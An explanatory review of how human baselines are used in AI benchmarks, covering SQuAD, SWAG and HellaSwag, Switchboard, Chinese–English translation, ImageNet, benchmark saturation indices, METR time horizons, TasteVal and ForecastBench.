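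But a score obtained this way is a poor measure of headroom. A model that scored 80% on V\* would be 19 points below people by the published score and 19 points above them by the guided-search score. A reader could conclude from the first gap that models have a lot left to achieve, or from the second that they passed people long ago, but only if the model could see the images about as well as the people could.

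The defence also does not cover authors who present the gap as evidence that their benchmark is hard for machines. According to the *HumanVQA* audit, authors often use human scores to motivate a benchmark, and 40 of the 47 reported scores were above 70%. Authors who use a score this way need to show that people and models worked under similar conditions.

### What to report about a human test

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, requires reports to give at least the number of human participants and their qualifications. The 28 VQA reports that gave a human score without the number of participants would not meet even this minimum.

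The minimum is not enough to interpret a score, however. In *HumanVQA*, the same participants produced both the 66.9% and the 81.0%, so a report that gave only their number and qualifications would read the same for either score. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting these details as well:

- how long people could view each image, and whether they saw the question first
- the size and resolution of the image, and the viewing distance
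- the format of the answers
- how many people answered each item, and how far they agreed

They also recommend giving people and models the same items, options and scoring rule. If a benchmark depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in, or the report should state that the display limited their score.

The SuperGLUE audit also lists pay, practice and the method of combining answers. Each can change the human score even if the questions stay the same.

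The way models were tested needs a similar description. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to publish each model's configuration, declare any tools, and label the harness used for every result. It also provides replays of ARC-AGI-3 games, so readers can see which moves a model made. Chollet acknowledges that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers it acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

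## Benchmarks declared solved too early

The fourth premise is that a high score on one set of items means a model has mastered the task. Researchers can test this premise by altering the items slightly, or by asking the same kind of question about different material, and checking whether people and models still score as well. They did so for several of the five benchmarks below, on which machines appeared to match or beat people between 2015 and 2018. The follow-up work also exposed problems with the other premises, most often with the human score.

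None of these five benchmarks separates the best models in 2026, and later systems have passed the human score that started the argument on most of them.

### SQuAD: a lead on one of two measures

In January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba each submitted a system to SQuAD 1.1 that outscored people on exact match. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quotes Luo Si, an Alibaba chief scientist, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft announced "human parity". The table shows the two systems and some later ones from Stanford University's leaderboard:

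| Entry | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 82.30 | 91.22 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ | 3 January 2018 | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ | 5 January 2018 | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| Microsoft, nlnet | 26 September 2018 | 85.95 | 91.68 |
| Google, BERT ensemble | 5 October 2018 | 87.43 | 93.16 |
| LG, ANNA | 24 July 2021 | 90.62 | 95.72 |

On F1, which gives partial credit, both January systems scored more than 2.5 points below people. No system on the leaderboard passed the human F1 until late September. The January systems' exact-match leads over people were only about 33 questions out of 9,533 for Microsoft and 13 for Alibaba. Both leads are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.4 points for a score near 82% on that many questions.

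The human score also understated how well people could answer, because crowdworkers lost credit for reasonable answers that differed from other crowdworkers' answers. Full Fact gives the example of someone who placed the Scottish Parliament in "Edinburgh" when two others had answered "Scottish Parliament building". Systems could learn how much detail an answer usually includes from more than 87,000 training questions, which may be why they reached the human score on exact match about nine months before they reached it on F1.

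Some of the exaggeration came from the press. Microsoft's announcement quoted Ming Zhou, one of its research managers, as saying that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. In an earlier post, Microsoft had reported its researchers' warning that AI systems were good only at very specific tasks. Fortune nevertheless ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The story also described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, not the test. One of SQuAD's creators told The Verge that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". Luo Si's statement was just as sweeping as the headline, though, so the press did not invent the broad claim.

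### One distracting sentence

Six months before the announcements, researchers already had evidence that SQuAD scores overstated how well systems could read. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made the sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and some other words with their opposites.
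2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. Combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

One question is which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer in the passage is Prague. In the added sentence, someone called Tadakatsu moves to Chicago in 1881. A careful reader would ignore it, but a system that matches words from the question may answer "Chicago".

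Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions. In the harsher version, they tried up to five added sentences on each system and kept whichever led to the worst answer. In the milder version, they added one sentence at random.

| | Original passage | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average F1 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

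The milder version, which adds one random sentence, is the fairer comparison because people make occasional careless mistakes, and keeping the worst of five results would lower their score even if the added sentences had no effect. In the milder version, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost 28.8 on average. Every system lost at least 20 points, including those with the highest original scores.

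The experiment shows that a system could score around 80 on SQuAD while relying heavily on matching words, because few of the original passages contained a sentence that would reveal this. The 16 systems tested did not include the two that beat the human score in 2018, so the experiment does not show how those two would have done.

Training on passages with distracting sentences helped, but the improvement, like the original skill, could be narrow. Jia and Liang retrained a system on passages where the distracting sentence always came at the end. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) found that this system failed when the sentence was moved to the front. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. Placing the distracting sentences at random positions during training removed this shortcut.

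### New passages and unanswerable questions

Miller and colleagues tested whether SQuAD scores carried over to other texts. They followed SQuAD's original procedure to build four new test sets, one each from other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then ran more than 100 systems from the leaderboard on all four sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

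| Source of the new passages | Average drop for systems, F1 | Drop for people, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set supports the view that progress on SQuAD was real. Years of competition on one test could have produced systems that fitted its particular questions, but Miller and colleagues found no sign of this. XLNet, one of the best systems, had the same F1 as the researchers on the original questions, and both lost 2.7 points on the new ones:

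| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the researchers) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The researchers collected the sets in the last two columns in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the text. From Wikipedia to product reviews, the human score fell by 0.3 points and XLNet's fell by 10.6. Noisier answers in the Amazon set cannot explain the whole difference, because they would have lowered the human score too. XLNet had therefore matched people at answering questions about Wikipedia passages, but not at answering the same kind of question about product reviews.

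The average drops make the best systems look worse than they were, because the average includes many older systems. On the Amazon set, the older BiDAF lost 21 points, while BERT-Large lost 11.9. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on every new set too, so the benchmark remained a good way to rank systems even though it overstated how close the best ones were to human performance. Microsoft later acknowledged that reading systems of this kind did less well on documents from specialised fields.

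Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a system can pick the most likely phrase without checking that it answers the question. In SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had meanwhile added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer but for which it contains a plausible wrong answer. One model design had scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, 5.4 points behind people. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 66.3, which was 23.2 points behind, although part of the wider gap comes from scoring people by majority vote. A program that never answered anything would have scored 48.9.

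This gap closed too. The leaderboard's first SQuAD 2.0 entries appeared in May 2018, and by 20 March 2019 a system based on BERT had beaten the human scores by 0.3 points on exact match and 0.02 on F1. By June 2021 the best system was about four points above the human score on both measures. The results on distracting sentences and product reviews come from systems built between 2016 and 2020, so they are not evidence that models in 2026 have the same weaknesses.

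### SWAG: answers without the question

In August 2018, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the start of the next one, followed by four possible endings. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings come from real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The researchers used simple programs to find wrong endings that were recognizable by their style and replaced them with less obvious ones.

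Zellers and colleagues measured human accuracy on 100 SWAG questions. One crowdworker scored 82.8%, the paper's first author scored 85.0%, and a majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 88.0%. The best model scored 59.2%. They wrote that there was "a lot of headroom" and that the true upper bound was probably above 88%.

Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported a score of 86.3%, higher than the single crowdworker and the expert but 1.7 points below the vote of five. *The New York Times* covered the result under a headline about a machine that could finally finish your sentence. However, each human score was based on only 100 questions and has a standard error of more than three points, so BERT's score was not clearly different from any of them.

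In Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, some of SWAG's creators investigated how BERT had done it. They trained and tested the model on versions of SWAG with information removed:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The context and the four endings | 86.7% |
| The endings only | 74.8% |
| The endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

On SWAG, where guessing would score 25%, BERT could identify the right ending three times out of four without seeing the preceding text. Even with the words scrambled, it scored slightly higher than the best earlier model had on the intact text. The machine-written endings evidently differed in style from the human ones, and BERT had learned to detect the difference. When the researchers repeated the filtering, this time using BERT to remove easily detected endings, its accuracy stayed at about 75% or higher with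 endings from SWAG's original language model. With endings from GPT, a newer model, it fell below 30%.

The experiment proves that the clues existed, but not that BERT relied on them alone, since the context added about 12 points. The original SWAG paper warned that subtle clues probably remained and suggested filtering the dataset again once better models were available.

### HellaSwag and the same fault again

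HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. Its endings are longer than SWAG's, and it used BERT to filter out wrong endings that were easy to spot. Groups of five people voting on each answer scored 95.6%, while BERT scored 47.3%.

Adversarial filtering exaggerated how much worse BERT was than people at the underlying task. The researchers also replaced wrong endings that people found realistic, which raised the human score on the video-caption questions from about 60% to 94%. The experiments with missing context are better evidence that BERT lacks common sense than its low score on a test designed to be hard for it.

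Zellers and colleagues proposed that researchers keep building new datasets against the best current models. They would consider the task itself solved only when researchers can no longer make a dataset that is easy for people and hard for models.

Models caught up with humans on HellaSwag within four years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 95.3%, within half a point of the human vote. But HellaSwag had much the same fault as the older dataset. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from HellaSwag's questions or replaced it with meaningless filler, and about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored about 92% with the context and 70% without it. All ten models in one comparison could answer the same 18% of the questions without context.

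Chizhov and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 validation questions, and checked a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Gemini flagged glaringly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions, more than one correct ending in 8.0%, and a wrong answer key in 1.1%. A perfect model that chose at random between two correct endings would lose about 5 points to the last two faults, so scores around 95% may already be the highest a model can reach honestly. HellaSwag still appears in reports on new models, including Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, but small differences between top scores are weak evidence of differences in commonsense.

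### Switchboard: which transcribers count as human

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. A human error rate of about 4% had circulated since the 1990s, with little published evidence for it.

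In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. To get a human score, they added the test recordings to the weekly batch of work that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers that this was a test. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. This was a good way to measure how professionals perform in their ordinary work, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

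IBM wanted to know how well people could do. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers with good records on earlier projects, and a fourth to check their work. They reported the best of the three checked results. Both companies also tested calls between friends and relatives from a second collection, CallHome:

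| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate for people | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's estimate for people | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system made fewer errors than people according to Microsoft's estimate of human error, but more according to IBM's own. On CallHome, the choice of transcribers changed the measured human error rate by 4.5 points, far more than the 0.7-point difference between the two systems. Microsoft's estimate measures a routine commercial service, while IBM's measures the best performer in a small, selected group, which is closer to a ceiling on human performance. Microsoft's comparison therefore supports the claim that its system matched a normal transcription service, but not that people could do no better.

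The fourth premise was doubtful too. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training data. This overlap may help explain why machines were much further behind people on CallHome than on Switchboard.

Microsoft said in its announcement that parity did not mean perfection, since people also mishear words. In August 2017, ten months after its original claim, the company matched IBM's stricter estimate of human error on Switchboard, 5.1%. By 2021 an IBM team had reached 4.3%, below both human estimates, and described the benchmark as practically at its limit.

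Machines had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard's phone calls, but this did not guarantee that they would do equally well with other speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are out of date in 2026, but the study shows that a single low error rate could hide large differences between groups of speakers.

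### Chinese–English news: judging sentences or articles

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. No answer key lists every good translation, so they had bilingual crowdworkers rate individual sentences from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. By this standard, their best system matched the professional translations they had commissioned.

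The claim was narrower than many later accounts of it, since the paper's title limits it to one direction of translation and one kind of text. Microsoft released the translations so that others could check the result, and two groups did so within months.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowdworkers with professional translators. Each translator saw a human and a machine version and chose the better one, first for how accurately it conveyed the original and separately for how well it read in English. Some comparisons showed single sentences and others whole articles. The table gives the results for accuracy:

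| Translators saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The machine translation's lead on single sentences was small enough to be chance, but the human translation's lead on whole articles was statistically significant. The professionals thought the human version read better in English in both settings. Some mistakes only show up when a reader sees more than one sentence, such as a company's name translated in two different ways.

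In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had originally been written in English. Translators had put them into Chinese for an earlier contest, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the language it was translated from, which makes it easier to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine output. Some of the human translations contained errors, which lowered the human standard.

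Hassan and colleagues followed the accepted method of the time, and their result was correct for what they measured. The mistake was to treat ratings of separate sentences as a measure of how well a system translates news. The same problem affected later contests. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professionals rescore the leading Chinese–English and English–German systems from 2020 with the full articles in view. The professionals clearly preferred human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowdworkers.

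Translation systems have since improved greatly, and general language models now compete with specialised ones. The 2025 report from the field's annual contest is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Parity on ordinary news sentences is therefore no longer a useful target in 2026, and researchers look for remaining weaknesses in harder texts.

### ImageNet: one person's error rate

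In the ImageNet challenge, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Each photograph had one correct label even if it showed several things, so a system could make five guesses and was right if any of them matched the label.

The human error rate of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015). It is the error rate of one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500. A second person labelled 258 images after practising on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Both people labelled 204 of the same images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. The paper could therefore have reported a human error rate of 2.4% for the pair's combined answers, 5.1% for the person who practised more, or 12.0% for the person who practised less.

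In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". This was 0.16 points lower than Karpathy's error rate, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of images alone. He and colleagues cautioned in the paper that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that their system still made mistakes on images that were trivial for people.

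In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, allowing several per image. Recent gains by the best models were much smaller on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning the quirks of the original labelling. The best models' answers also matched the new labels more closely than the original labels did, so the original labels were no longer a reliable way to measure improvements among the best models.

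In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues relabelled 40,000 images and spent months training five people to use all 1,000 categories. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people still scored about 4 points higher than the models. The models were good at telling similar animals apart, which most people never learn to do.

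The researchers also used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that another team collected by closely following the original procedure. People were about as accurate on it as on the original images, while every model did worse. As with the product reviews in SQuAD, the stable human score suggests that the new photographs were not simply harder or worse labelled. Five years after the first claim, models had matched a well-trained person on the original photographs but were less reliable on new ones.

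By then the AI Index was reporting that scores on some of the largest image benchmarks had begun to flatten and that the field needed harder benchmarks. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake on ImageNet by a few leading models, which scored up to about 97% when any correct label counted. Nearly half of these mistakes were acceptable answers, while about 40% were plainly wrong to a human reviewer. ImageNet therefore has little left to measure in 2026, although the 2022 models with near-perfect scores still made some mistakes that a person would not.

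### The five cases compared

The numbers in the last column refer to the four premises, which concern the ceiling (1), the answer key (2), the test conditions (3) and mastery of the task (4).

| Case | Ceiling used | Failed premise |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, January 2018 | One crowdworker's answer marked against others', 82.3% exact match | 1: later human scores were higher. 4: systems lost far more than people on altered or unfamiliar passages. |
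| SWAG, October 2018 | An expert's 85.0% and a five-person vote of 88.0%, on 100 questions | 4: the style of the endings gave many answers away. |
| Switchboard, October 2016 | A commercial service's routine transcripts, 5.9% word errors | 1: selected transcribers made fewer errors. |
| Chinese–English news, March 2018 | Crowdworkers' ratings of professional translations, one sentence at a time | 1: the human translations contained errors. 4: the result did not hold for whole articles or for text first written in Chinese. |
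| ImageNet, February 2015 | One trained person's error rate, 5.1% | 1: the figure depended on who took the test. 2: many images had more than one right label. 4: models lost accuracy on new photographs and people did not. |

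## Judging what is left when models outscore people

Once models outscore the people tested, the gap between human and model scores no longer shows how much models can still improve. Researchers can instead compare the best models with one another, check how consistently a model gets easy questions right, or compare models with stronger people.

### Saturation without a human score

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation without using people at all. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, they argue, and models that have all passed the human score may still differ clearly from one another. In their definition, a saturated benchmark meets two conditions:

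1. The top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically.
2. Those scores are near the benchmark's ceiling.

They call a benchmark "stagnated" if it meets only the first condition. The leading models may all be held back by a limitation that a new method could remove, or the test may be too noisy to show the differences between them.

To measure how closely the top models are bunched, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n items:

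SE = √((s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that the largest benchmarks don't look unsaturated purely because of their size. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand.

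This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.90 on 400 items. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.09) ÷ 20), or 0.090. R is then 0.22 and the index is 0.95. With all 400 items in the formula, the standard error is 0.020, R is 0.99 and the index is 0.38. The table gives the index for the same two scores on tests of different sizes:

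| Items | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | Almost 0 |

On 10,000 items, a two-point gap is about five ordinary standard errors, so a conventional test would easily detect the difference between the models. Yet the index is 0.78, and Akhtar and colleagues class values from 0.7 to 0.9 as high saturation and values above 0.9 as very high.

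Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Computing the index with the full number of items instead of its square root left only 11 of the 60 in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

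Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more items had lower indices, and they recommend larger tests. Part of this result comes from the formula itself, which gives a larger test a lower index when the scores are the same. They found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private.

### The best score as a stand-in for the ceiling

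The index does not test the second condition, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The best model therefore always counts as being at the ceiling, even when its score is low. If the first- and fifth-ranked models scored 0.31 and 0.30 on 400 items, the index would be 0.995, higher than for the models that scored 0.92 and 0.90.

They acknowledge that a cluster of low scores does not show that models have solved the task. They would call such a benchmark stagnated, but they add that researchers rarely know a benchmark's noise and ceiling well enough to tell stagnation from saturation. For instance, some researchers thought a plateau on the EEG benchmark TUAB was near the limit until a new method scored far higher.

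To separate the two cases, researchers need to estimate the ceiling independently of the leaderboard, for example by auditing the remaining errors. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news if the top scores are near that ceiling and the benchmark is a valid test of the skill, because models may then have mastered the task.

### Getting easy questions right every time

A high average can hide how often a model fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of failure with 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

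The questions come in families of four. Each of the 136 families has one original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways:

| Measure | What earns credit | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
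| Family pass@4 | At least one success over several tries | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | Success on all four related questions, consistently over repeated tries | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, so the weakest models could solve nearly every kind of question but did so very unreliably.

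Much of the drop from single tries to families follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four questions in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues chose questions that most people can answer, but a person who slipped on 3% of them would also score only about 88.5% on four in a row. The distance from 100% therefore measures unreliability rather than how far models are behind people.

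The stricter rule makes the best models easier to tell apart. The formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives a saturation index of roughly 0.85 (high) for the top five models' single-try scores and about 0.48 (moderate) for their family scores. A benchmark that looks nearly saturated under one scoring rule can still be useful under another.

The failure rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues used a form of adversarial filtering. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. A failure on the question also had to look absurd to an ordinary reader.

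The results are more useful for showing where models are weak. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure how hard each task is instead of to set a score that models must reach. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

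1. Hire skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models.
2. Take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours.
3. Run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from a task's length.
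4. Find the length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

The professionals METR hires work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR says they probably take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job, because they start without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours.

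A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising after models outperform the people tested. But it is only reliable while the set of tasks includes some that models usually fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. By May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the expanded set.

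METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. Its next update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

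METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on automatically scored tasks is therefore weak evidence about how well models do work that no program can score.

Measurement gets harder as models improve, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two attempts at each would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. The post's estimate for this is more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. That rate seems high, but failed attempts would add to the cost without producing a usable time.

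Failed attempts also affect the horizons. METR counts only successes, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and two others abandon it, METR records its length as three hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%, because the tasks they had solved were harder for people than METR's times implied. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one METR describes, and nobody knows whether the two cancel out.

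ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

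The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

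### The best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with the best of several experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. It aims to measure how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well they write code. The test-taker therefore describes each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

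Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human reference for that problem.

The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two attempts end with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing needed to reach the lower score.

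| | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert attempt | 1 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on seven of the problems | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |

Opus 5.5 was clearly more efficient than the experts, while Fable 5.1's lead could be due to chance. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

The comparison favored people in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn picked the best human attempt after seeing the results but averaged six attempts by each model. But only about three experts tried each problem, so the best attempt may still be well below what people could achieve.

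Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems so that the best possible score would be far above an expert's, which leaves room to measure models that outscore people. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the best models have almost reached the 100% cap.

How fast models are improving on TasteVal depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, so they now reach an expert's score much sooner. The quality of their final results after the full 40 hours, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

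Records of individual attempts show some weaknesses that the multiplier does not. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the lack of new components reflects a limit on what the problems brought out, not a human advantage.

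The problems are also easier to grade than most research. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of them so that models could no longer see their scores, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were only four problems, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores.

One part of Jaffe and Sherburn's study estimates the remaining room for improvement without using people. They asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Always guessing that an experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale that adjusts for how much scores usually changed. To estimate the unavoidable error, they repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each. The results varied enough that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211.

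Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. The lower figure, 0.211, is the equivalent of the Bayes error for labels, and it gives a better idea of the room left for improvement than any comparison with people could. It leaves out noise from the coding model, which might carry out the same instructions in slightly different ways, so the true limit is probably higher and the remaining gap somewhat smaller.

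### Forecasts compared with a crowd's

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests predictions of future events, so there is no answer key to memorise. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

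The human reference is a demanding one, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objects that comparing this median with a single model is unfair, because the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection applies less to the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, which combines several models.

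In spring 2026, superforecasters still led models by 0.017 points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems already had. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions generated from economic and other data.

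Parity here means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, so its overall result was easily compatible with no difference. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, which is weaker support for parity.

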